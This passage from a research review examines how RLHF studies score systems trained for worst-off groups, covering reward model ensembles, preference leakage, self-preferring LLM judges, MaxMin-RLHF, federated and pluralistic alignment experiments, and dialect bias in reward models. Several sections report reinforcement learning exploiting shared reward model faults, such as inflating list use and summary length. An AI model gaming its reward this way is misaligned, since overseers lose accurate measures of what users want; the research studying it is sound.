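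These figures are extrapolated, and several things could change them. The curves fitted to the experiments don't start at zero, so the ratio of two gains depends on more than √log M. If gains were proportional to log M instead, the minority would get 60% of the majority's gain. The experiments used 300 comparisons per prompt, so 1,000 comparisons would cover only three or four prompts. A real group's comparisons would probably cover many more prompts, so they might be more informative. A reward model that learned from both groups could also do better for the minority where the two groups' tastes agree.

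### Scorers with the same labels or pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues had no gold model, but their best-of-n comparison shows how much inflation depends on shared pretraining. For reward models with 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same human preferences, the average score of the chosen summaries rose by these amounts over a single random summary:

| Candidates | Reward model that chose | Others built on the same pretrained copy | Others built on different copies |
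|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

Reward models built on a different copy from the chooser's registered 76% of the chooser's gain, regardless of the number of candidates. Those built on the same copy registered 89% or 90%. The normal model of selection predicts a constant share. The real share may be well below 76%, because faults in the labels would raise the figures in all three columns.

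Averaging reward models produced summaries that more often beat the original system's, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same labels. With 64 candidates, the win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an average of five built on one pretrained copy, and 90.0% for an average of five built on different pretrained copies.

Reinforcement learning optimized harder against the reward models. On a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, a fairly strong KL penalty gave similar results for a single reward model (1.43 on the larger reward model's scale) and an average of five built on different copies (1.51). With a quarter of that penalty, the system trained on a single reward model fell to −0.35. Averaging prevented a collapse but not overoptimization, as the system trained on the average scored 1.22, down from 1.75 at an intermediate penalty.

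All five reward models shared some faults. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the average of the models' scores, about half of the system's responses were lists. On the summarization task, the summaries doubled in length.

More overoptimization was visible in the reinforcement learning runs when PaLM 2, the outside judge, scored them than when the larger reward model did. This suggests that sharing labels had inflated the larger model's scores.

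*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found more benefit from averaging and similar methods, using the OpenAI design with a gold model. The labels may explain part of the difference. A gold model labels by one consistent rule, whereas human labels can contain misleading patterns that every reward model learns. If so, experiments with gold models underestimate the error that reward models share.

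### Judges related to the source of the training data

To test for preference leakage, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. Each large model then judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher, the model whose answers it was trained on, exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

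With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the teachers, the score was 23.6% for Mistral students and 27.9% for Qwen students. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero for both, so using the same model as teacher and judge doesn't always produce a measurable bias. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the score fell as the relation became more distant:

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
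|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Judge had taught that model, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students learned by imitating their teachers' answers. When the teachers instead only marked which of two responses was better, the score was 5.2%. Marking responses is closer to what a training scorer does, so the larger figures probably exaggerate the leakage from preference training. However, the 5.2% result came from training on a fixed set of response pairs, and reinforcement learning could exploit a judge much further.

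The leakage score can also be positive without favouritism. Suppose the first teacher judges accurately, and its student wins 70% of the time because it really is better. The second teacher guesses, so each student wins half the time under it. The leakage score is then 21%. Differences in judge accuracy are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, since the score also increased with the share of training data that came from the teacher.

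A smaller test used human choices as the reference. GPT-4 sometimes chose the response from a model trained on its outputs when people preferred another model's response. It made this error 17.8 percentage points more often than the reverse error. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

Leakage was weakest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger for subjective ones, which is a concern for any judge of what a group likes. Much of the leakage seems to depend on style. In one comparison, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the responses in a neutral style.

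*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a judge can pass on a preference to a student model through scores alone. The judge was the student's own base model, instructed to love a particular animal, such as elephants, and the student learned only from the judge's scores. The researchers compared this student with a second one whose judge loved a different animal, to cancel out changes that reinforcement learning would have caused anyway. Each student's preferences moved towards its own judge's animal. A judge built on the same base model might pass on a mistaken idea of what a group wants in the same way, though the experiment didn't test this.

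Using unrelated judges for training and evaluation can change which system looks best. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) trained a large ranking model on one LLM judge's labels, trained a smaller model to imitate it, and evaluated both with a second judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smaller model scored 0.771 and its teacher 0.577. The paper suggests that the large model had learned the first judge's quirks, while the smaller one lacked the capacity to copy them. It also notes that the separation doesn't extend to the judges' pretraining data.

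### Judges that rate their own answers

A judge and the system it scores are most closely related when they are the same model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), GPT-4 preferred its own text in 88% of comparisons and the alternative in 3%, with the rest ambiguous. But GPT-4 may often have written the better text. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore separates legitimate self-preference, where the judge's answer is better, from harmful self-preference.

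A judge that can't answer a question correctly may also be bad at telling which answer is right, so it may choose its own inferior answer without favoring it as its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. The judges often preferred that answer too. When the researchers reproduced four earlier studies, uncertainty about which answer is right accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

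The remaining bias was larger in more capable models. On a set of general instructions, the corrected bias was zero or slightly negative for Qwen2.5 judges with up to 3 billion parameters, but 11.9 percentage points for the one with 32 billion.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even where a computer program could check the answers. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if the code was its own than if it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so this ratio compares two small error rates, and some of its own failures were unusually hard to spot. When code was compared within four bands of similar difficulty, the ratio was zero in the easiest band and between 7 and 15 in the other three. On medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself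 about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a majority vote of five judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. In a separate test on following instructions, a panel of judges from five model families showed less self-preference than its individual members, but still some.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then rated all the sets on a seven-point scale. After adjustment for set quality and judge strictness, self-preference was 0.003 points among the eight judges that made meaningful distinctions. Telling a judge that a set was its own rather than another model's raised the rating by about 0.4 points, no matter which model had chosen it.

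Hiding authorship removes the effect of such labels, but not a bias towards familiar style. In Li and colleagues' leakage experiments, the judges could barely recognize their own students' responses, yet they still tended to favour them. A simple text classifier identified which student had written a response 82% of the time, so the teachers' influence was detectable in the text.

### Experiments with known groups

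Few controlled experiments include groups with different preferences. One that does is *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), which tests a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model and prioritises the worst-off group. In a simulation, the researchers gave each group its own true reward function and trained on 300 labelled pairs. They measured how much true reward each group lost because the trained system misidentified the best option for that group. The largest loss in any group was smaller with this method than with standard training or a simpler method of reweighting the groups.

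Worst-group training can therefore improve the true outcome for the worst-off group. But the simulated rewards had the mathematical form the method assumed, so training had little systematic error to exploit.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examined whether one model can pass its leaning towards a group to another model. The researchers trained pairs of teacher models on opinion data so that the two teachers in each pair leaned towards different groups, such as religious groups. Student models then learned from the teachers' answers to ordinary test questions. For all three student models tested, the version taught by the first group's teacher agreed more with that group, on average, than the version taught by the other teacher.

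On one test, the students might have picked up the leaning from how often the teachers chose each answer option, because the opinion training had changed those frequencies. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the frequencies changed much less, but the students still acquired the leaning. A system and its judge could therefore both acquire a bias towards one group from a shared teacher, even if their training data contained no opinions.

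None of these experiments gives two groups separate gold models, trains a proxy for each on unequal amounts of data, and optimizes a system for whichever proxy score is lower. Such an experiment would show, at least for simulated groups, how much of a rise in the worst-group score is real, without human raters.

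## How published studies of worst-off groups have scored their own results

In the MaxMin-RLHF paper, Chakraborty and colleagues ran a small experiment with two invented groups whose preferences followed known rules. They drew 80% of the preference data from one group and 20% from the other, then trained a system to raise the lower of the two groups' predicted rewards. They scored its outputs with the rules that had generated the preferences, so they knew the true reward. In their larger experiment, GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results. Later studies have used other substitutes for the groups' own ratings, some much less closely tied to training.

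### What the MaxMin algorithm optimizes

The objective is to find the system π that maximizes

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r_u is the reward model for group u, which the algorithm has fitted to one of its clusters of users. In each round, it uses proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method, to raise the lowest group's score.

The reward models therefore determine which group is worst off as well as how to help it. Their scores include arbitrary constants, and the published algorithm has no step that puts these on a common scale. If one group's reward model scores everything two points too high, the algorithm may ignore that group no matter how badly the system serves it.

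Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with a proof that a single reward model must fail someone. Let φ be the parameters of a reward model fitted to everyone and φ_u those of one fitted to group u alone. Then

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the data and D is a limit on the size of the features that the reward model uses. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. A group that supplies 10% of the data has a lower bound nine times as large as the group that supplies 90%.

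The proof assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the sampling error that makes a small group's reward model easy to exploit. It is an argument against using one reward model for everyone, but it doesn't guarantee that a system optimized against several estimated reward models will satisfy the groups.

### Known tastes and simulated tastes

In the small experiment, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote film reviews. The majority preferred positive reviews, with positivity measured by an existing sentiment classifier, and the minority preferred short ones. A system trained with a single reward model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The MaxMin system wrote reviews that were positive and short.

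This evaluation avoids circularity because Chakraborty and colleagues measured length directly. If the system had learned to exploit a mistake in how the minority's reward model judged length, they would have seen the failure. However, the groups were unusually easy to reconcile. The majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short positive review suited both. The researchers also reported only the true rewards. Without the reward models' scores for the same outputs, readers can't calculate how much of a predicted gain was real.

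The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open-weight chat model, and three pairs of groups with opposed tastes. Each group consisted of 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing, and GPT-4 made their choices according to a one-sentence instruction. One group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could easily understand, for example, and its counterpart wanted answers that only a doctoral student in the field could follow. GPT-4 then compared each trained system's answers to 50 new prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. These are the win rates, in per cent:

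| Simulated group | MaxMin | Single reward, equal mix | Single reward, 10:1 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1A: simple enough for a child | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| P1B: only for doctoral students | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| P2A: concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| P2B: very informative | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| P3A: friendly and funny | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| P3B: unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison for MaxMin, because the MaxMin reward models apparently learned from equal numbers of users in the two groups. The last column shows a system whose single reward model was trained on a 10:1 mix. MaxMin beat that system by 10 to 15 points for the second group in each pair, but this lead combines the effect of the method with the effect of having more minority data.

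MaxMin's advantages over the equal mix were small. The largest was 8 points, for the doctoral students, and the other five ranged from 0.8 to 2.9. With 50 prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 10, or less if the two systems tend to win on the same prompts. Averaged over the second group in each pair, the advantage was 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 6 if the comparisons were independent. All six differences favoured MaxMin, which is mildly encouraging, but they come from only three pairs of trained systems.

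A larger set of prompts would reduce this noise but not the errors that GPT-4 made in both roles. For example, if GPT-4 wrongly assumed that doctoral students like jargon, more jargon would raise the win rate.

The win rates also suggest that GPT-4 was responding to more than the groups' stated tastes. If a system gives both groups the same answers and their tastes are exactly opposed, every win with one group is a loss with the other, so the two win rates should add up to 100%. The totals for MaxMin are 117.5%, 110.5% and 113.3%, while those for the 10:1 system are all within about a point of 100%. The MaxMin answers may have been better in ways that any reader would appreciate, or they may have had features that GPT-4 favors whatever its instructions. The paper doesn't make clear whether the prompts told the system which group to write for, but if they did, that alone would explain the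 totals.

### The same predictor for training and scoring

GPT-4 was at least a different model from the reward models used to train MaxMin. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) evaluated its systems with the same scorer it used in training. In federated training, each group keeps its data private and sends only scores to a central server. The groups were countries in a set of international opinion surveys with 2,554 multiple-choice questions. The language model had to estimate how popular each answer to a question would be. Each country had a small predictor trained on its survey data, and the reward measured how closely the language model's estimates matched the predictor's.

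Srewa and colleagues then reported the same rewards as their alignment scores. One reward was based on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of estimates have the same proportions. With that reward, the worst-off country's score rose from 0.77 before reinforcement learning to about 0.90. The surveys record the share of respondents who chose each answer, so the researchers could have compared the outputs with those shares instead of reusing the predictors.

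They did score every system on several measures, including ones it hadn't trained on, and the results show how much a worst-group score can depend on the choice of measure. One set of systems trained on Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the answers but not the distances between them. The lowest country score on that measure rose from 0.13 to between 0.34 and 0.38, while the lowest cosine similarity fell from 0.77 to about 0.71. Both measures used the same predictors, so this check can reveal that a system exploits one formula, but not that it exploits a predictor's mistakes.

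The study also reports a fairness index, 1/(1 + (σ/μ)²) averaged over questions, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the countries' rewards for a question. It equals 1 when every country has the same reward, however low. For the systems trained on Kendall's tau, the index computed from KL divergence rose from 0.88 to at least 0.94 while the average divergence worsened from 0.40 to almost 0.50, so the countries became more equal partly because the systems served them worse.

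Srewa and colleagues recommend an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries with a history of low scores, but reverts to a plain average whenever the fairness index is 0.9 or higher. The index for cosine similarity was already 0.97 before reinforcement learning, so the rule probably did little more than average on that measure, and its results on several measures are identical to those of plain averaging. When the task was to rank the answers and the reward counted correct positions, the worst-off country scored 0.45 under the adaptive rule, 0.44 under training on the minimum and 0.47 under plain averaging. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's minimum, but the results table lists that figure as its average. The study therefore offers only weak support for worst-group training, even when results are measured with the scorer used in training.

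### One standard for groups that disagree

A scorer can be independent of training and still fail to measure group satisfaction. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used much better human data than the studies above. In it, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses without a reward model, so training involved no scorer that the models could exploit. The study compared groups' influence on training and did not test a method for the worst-off group.

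GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' outputs. Across seven base models, training on White participants' ratings produced models that scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than training on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's.

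These differences show that the source of the ratings affected the models, but they don't show which model each group would prefer. In the survey, after adjustment for other traits, Black participants had 44% greater odds than White participants of giving a higher emotional awareness rating. The two groups were applying different standards. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might write what Black readers regard as emotionally aware and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini, which applied one definition to everyone. Alternatively, the more generous ratings may have given the model less to learn from. Members of both groups would have to rate both models' outputs to separate these explanations.

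Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two experts, who independently assessed 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the judge applied the written definitions sensibly, but the experts didn't represent the groups. Participants in the original survey gave differing ratings to the same response in about 85% of cases, so agreement with two people is little evidence of agreement with conservatives or with Black Americans.

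The researchers paid participants about $6,000, or roughly $1.10 for each response rated on all five qualities. Another round of the same size could have covered several thousand of the new outputs, so cost alone doesn't explain the missing ratings. Researchers have also collected human ratings of machine-written text before, as in work on consensus statements.

### Choices that people had already made

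Some studies avoid a model's opinion by testing against past behaviour. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, trained language models to predict which of four films a user watched next. Their method, P-GRPO, changes how reinforcement learning decides whether a response was good. The usual version compares a response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. P-GRPO compares it with everything seen so far for that user's cluster:

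advantage = (R − μ_p) / σ_p

Here R is the reward, and μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of past rewards in cluster p. A fairly good answer for a group that is hard to please can then count as a success. The aim is to stop training from neglecting minority tastes, though the method doesn't maximize the minimum.

Training and testing used the same measure, whether the model picked the right film. This isn't circular in the way reusing a reward model is, because the viewing record is a fact about the user rather than an estimate that a system could learn to exploit. P-GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. A competing method reached 75.3% but had a gap of 23.2 points, which average accuracy alone would not have shown.

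Wang and colleagues clustered users by age, gender and occupation. When they replaced these clusters with random ones, accuracy fell to 72.0% and the gap widened to 18.4 points, so the original clusters contained information about people's choices. Clustering affected the gap less consistently than accuracy. A single cluster, which ignored group differences, produced a gap of 10.1 points, smaller than the 11.3 with ten clusters. The gap was 6.9 points with twenty clusters and 26.9 with fifty.

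Predicting a film also differs from writing an answer that someone likes. To test writing, the researchers trained models to write book reviews and to describe the next song a user would play, with a reward based on similarity to an existing text. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B then compared the results with those of ordinary training, and P-GRPO came out ahead in every cluster. A second judge, Google's Gemma-2-27B, gave the same overall ranking but often a different verdict on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for books and 0.52 for music. P-GRPO's win rate was 67% to 75% for books and 50% to 56% for music, depending on the judge and the wording of its instructions.

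The judges hadn't supplied the training reward, so this is a better test than one that reuses the training scorer. But GPT-OSS-120B was given the same reference text that the reward was based on, so it could have given higher scores to outputs because training had made them resemble that text. Wang and colleagues also had no information about the book reviewers, so they grouped the reviews by star rating rather than grouping people. A reader who loved one book and hated another would belong to two groups.

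*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used the preferences of real people in real countries, taken from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbots' responses. For each of seven countries, the study adapted a general-purpose reward model to local preferences and tested it on people whose ratings were not in the training data. Unlike a random split of the conversations, this protects against memorizing individual tastes.

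The method first discards comparisons on which the general reward model already agrees with the local annotator. It then reduces the weight of comparisons on which the two disagree strongly, using

W = min(exp([g(y₊) − g(y₋)] / β), 1)

where g is the general reward model's score, y₊ is the response that the annotator preferred, y₋ is the other one, and β controls how sharply the weight falls. If β is 1 and the general reward model scores the rejected response two points higher, the comparison gets a weight of 0.14. The reasoning is that mild disagreements probably reflect local taste, while extreme ones may be mistakes or preferences that the developers don't want to amplify.

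With an OpenAssistant reward model as the starting point, average accuracy in predicting held-out people's choices was 58.6% before adaptation, 62.1% after ordinary training on each country's data, and 63.4% with the best version of the new method. The lowest accuracy for any country was 59.9% with both ordinary training (Australia) and the new method (Chile).

Oh and colleagues also tested a subset of comparisons meant to capture what is distinctive about each country. Training only on disagreements with the general reward model gave 63.0% accuracy on this subset but 46.9% on the full test, while their own method scored 28.7% on the subset. They regard very high accuracy on the subset as a possible sign of bias, so the general reward model influences both what the local model learns and what counts as learning too much. If a minority's strongest disagreements with the mainstream are sincere,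 this design treats some of its real preferences as noise.

The study involved no newly trained chatbot, so even the full test measures only how well a reward model predicts recorded choices.

### The designs side by side

This table covers only some of the relevant studies, so it doesn't show how common each design is. It includes work on group differences that doesn't maximize the minimum, as well as the simulation from *Group Robust Preference Optimization*.

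| Experiment | Source of preferences | How groups were defined | What scored the result | Overlap with training | Did group members rate new outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-2 | Sentiment classifier and length rule | Assigned | The same two rules | Complete, but the rules define the truth | No real members |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, Tulu2-7B | GPT-4 | Instructions to GPT-4, then clustering | GPT-4 | Same model supplied the labels | No real members |
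| *Group Robust Preference Optimization*, simulation | Known reward functions | Assigned | The known reward functions | Complete, but the functions define the truth | No real members |
| Srewa and colleagues | Survey answers, through predictors | Country | The same predictors | Training scorer reused | No |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 participants | Gender, politics, ethnicity | GPT-4o-mini | No training scorer or shared labels | No; two experts checked 50 |
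| Wang and colleagues, films | Viewing records | Clusters by age, gender and occupation | Held-out viewing records | Same measure, but based on real choices | No |
| Wang and colleagues, books and music | Existing texts | Star ratings; clusters of listening histories | Two LLM judges | Reference texts shared with the training reward | No |
| Oh and colleagues | PRISM participants | Country | Held-out participants' past choices | General reward model shaped training and one test | No new outputs to rate |

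Members of the groups did not rate the finished system's outputs in any of these experiments. Errors in the predictors could have inflated Srewa and colleagues' results, whereas Ali and colleagues' results are more likely to reflect a standard that some groups don't share. Adding an independent judge would help with the first problem but not the second.

### What simulated groups are good for

Using GPT-4 as both annotator and judge can reasonably be defended. In the simulation, GPT-4 instructed to prefer unfriendly answers is the group itself, not an estimate of some group of people, so its judgments are the ground truth, just as a gold reward model's scores would be. The trained reward models are the proxies, and GPT-4 is the right judge of whether optimizing against them worked. The evaluation becomes circular only if the result is treated as evidence about people.

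Known preferences also let researchers find out why a method fails. With real users, a disappointing result could mean that the clustering was wrong, that the reward models were inaccurate or that reinforcement learning exploited them. In a simulation, researchers can check each step separately and change one condition at a time, as Chakraborty and colleagues did when they varied the ratio of the two groups from 1:1 to 10:1. A method that can't serve two groups with simple, stable and fully known tastes is unlikely to do better with real ones, so a simulation can rule out bad algorithms without a study of real users.

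Wang and colleagues used simulated groups to vary how much writing styles overlap, which would be hard to do with real people. They created ten sets of seven fictional reviewers, ranging from sets with very different styles to sets whose styles largely overlapped. As the overlap increased, the average reward under P-GRPO fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The researchers interpret this as the method safely reverting to ordinary training when groups are hard to tell apart. Confirming that would also require ordinary training's results on each set, which they don't report.

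Success in a simulation is harder to carry over to people, because simulated groups tend to be far more uniform than real ones. Every member of a group simulated with GPT-4 follows the same one-sentence instruction. Ali and colleagues measured how much members of their real groups agreed about toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A reward model trained on such a group has to learn an average from people who often contradict one another, usually with fewer labels than a simulation could supply.

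## Comparing reward models and LLM judges with each group's recorded ratings

Some datasets record who gave each rating. Researchers can use them to check a scorer against real groups' ratings without recruiting new raters. This check can show whether the scorer is equally accurate for every group it stands in for, which worst-group methods depend on, but it doesn't replace ratings of a new system's outputs.

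### Whose opinions reward models score highly

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open-source reward models on two collections of opinions. One was PRISM, and the other was OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from American opinion surveys and the answers of 60 demographic groups. Yang gave a reward model each question with every possible answer in turn, then converted the scores into proportions:

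P(answer | question) = exp(r(question, answer)) / Σ exp(r(question, any answer))

Yang compared these proportions with the share of a group's members who chose each answer. The resulting alignment score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible mismatch.

The choice of reward model made the largest difference. On PRISM, alignment with respondents overall ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the reward models ranked the groups in a similar order. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between pairs of reward models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and were furthest from some religious groups and people with more extreme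 political views.

The conversion into proportions makes these results harder to interpret. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would leave its preferences unchanged but make the proportions far more extreme. A reward model whose scores hardly vary gives every answer nearly the same proportion, so it resembles any group that is evenly divided. Some of the differences between reward models, and perhaps some of the ranking of groups, could therefore come from the spread of the scores and answers. The survey answers also record people's opinions, not their satisfaction with a chatbot. Someone with firm views on gun control might be satisfied with a balanced summary that matches none of the survey's options.

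Yang then tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups. One method put a short self-description before the question (effect size 0.086), another told the reward model to answer as a member of the group (0.148), and a third added a survey question about the trait together with its answer (0.064). All three effects were statistically significant but small, and most reward models matched the groups better without steering. Steering also made two reward models more likely to prefer stereotyped sentences and one less likely. Yang collected most of the data in late 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

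### A test with dialect

A scorer can also be less accurate for a group because of how its members write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They then used automatic rules to convert the prompts and responses into African American Language and ran the test again. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada.

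All 17 reward models were less accurate on the converted text. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, ranged from 1 to 7, and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was in mainstream English, but preferred a response that supplied a PIN when the prompt was in dialect.

No speaker of the dialect rated the responses, which weakens this as evidence about group satisfaction. Mire and colleagues assumed that whichever response was better before the conversion was still better afterwards. In earlier work, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so some of the lost accuracy may come from unnatural text.

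The reward models also gave the converted responses lower scores than the originals, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Results were less consistent for pairs of human-written texts, mostly from social media. Six reward models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the dialect versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot responses, so neither test settles whether reward models generally score the dialect lower.

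When the prompt was in dialect, all 17 reward models scored a response in mainstream English above one in the same dialect. Whether this is an error depends on what speakers want from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less desirable than one that used standard American English. A reward model that favours mainstream responses could predict some speakers' satisfaction correctly, even if it learned the preference from data that included few of them.

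### Predicting a person's choice from a profile

An LLM judge is easier to direct than a reward model because a researcher can tell it whose opinion to give. *Profile prompting* means telling a judge to answer as a person with given demographic traits. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested an early form of this with four language models in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* They gave each model a description of a real person and two responses, and asked which response that person had preferred.

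GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy of 72.5% across four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. But one dataset was much easier because one response in each pair openly reflected the person's description. GPT-4 was right 94.6% of the time on that dataset. It averaged 65% on the other three, with 72.8% on PRISM, 63.5% on OpinionQA and 59.1% on responses to distressing news articles.

GPT-4 was more accurate on verdicts it labeled confident. About 80% of these were correct on OpinionQA and about 90% on PRISM, but confident verdicts made up only 16% of the OpinionQA cases and 12% of the PRISM cases. A developer who kept only these verdicts would discard most of the comparisons, and those left might overrepresent people whose tastes fit expectations about their group.

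The profiles may contain too little information. For each of 300 OpinionQA questions, Dong and colleagues gave three crowdworkers the same profile GPT-4 received. The crowdworkers' majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3%. A stronger model may therefore not do much better with the same profiles.

However, a judge could fail to predict individuals and still describe their group well. Suppose 60% of a group prefers response A. A judge that always chooses A will correctly predict the choices of 60% of members, and no judge that knows only which group a person belongs to could do better. But this judge will report a 100% win rate for A. A judge that gives A a probability of 60% would match the group's actual split. To evaluate a judge of group satisfaction, researchers need to compare its distribution of answers with the group's.

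### Comparing whole distributions

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* makes this comparison for 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The data consist of 43,402 judgments by 971 annotators, who rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were or how polite workplace emails were. Every rating was on a five-point scale. The researchers recorded the probability that a judge gave to each of the five points, and compared these probabilities (p) with the shares of a group's annotators who chose each point (q). They measured the difference by earth mover's distance:

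EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

P₁ is the probability of the lowest point, P₂ is the probability of the lowest two points together, and so on. Q₁ to Q₄ are the same totals for the group. If one distribution were a pile of earth, this would be the amount of earth one has to move to form the other, multiplied by the number of steps it travels. Dividing by 4, the largest possible distance, gives a similarity score:

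s = 1 − EMD(p, q) / 4

One Reddit comment in the data criticized laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Of the four men who rated it, two chose the second-lowest level of offensiveness and two chose the middle one. Of the four women, two chose the lowest level, one chose the middle and one chose the highest. The two groups have the same average rating, so comparing averages would show no difference between them. Without a profile, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model put almost all its probability on the third and fourth levels. The formula gave it a similarity of 0.76 to the men and 0.64 to the women. With a male profile, its similarity to the men rose to 0.91. With a female profile, it put 84% of its probability on the lowest level, and its similarity to the women rose only to 0.67.

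### The judges' default perspective

When given no profile, the judges came closest to White and college-educated annotators. On average, their similarity to White and to Black annotators differed by 0.089 for base models, which have only learned to continue text. The difference was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests and are the kind researchers usually use as judges. A difference of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one point on the scale. The judges matched men and women about equally well.

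Part of the racial difference arises because many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, and one person's rating is harder to match than a distribution that covers several points. Keeping one random rating per group for each text shrank the differences. But every instruction-tuned model still matched White annotators best, so the direction of the difference appears to be real even if its size is uncertain. The result for education was less stable. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models came closest to annotators with no more than a high school education.

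*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) found a similar pattern in judgments about what is legally reasonable. In the study, 26 language models and 500 people answered 25 questions, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, over 44 or university-educated, though this was rarely visible in single questions. The models' answers also varied less than people's. For example, nearly all the models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. An LLM judge that always gives the typical answer will miss the members of a group who disagree with it.

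*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared content moderation models with annotators from several world regions. In most of its tests, the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa.

The groups that scorers matched best in these studies differ from those in Yang's, where reward models came closest to people with less education. The studies also used different scorers, questions and measures. A developer therefore can't tell from a study of one scorer which groups another will misjudge, and has to test the one it plans to use.

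### What profile prompting does to each group

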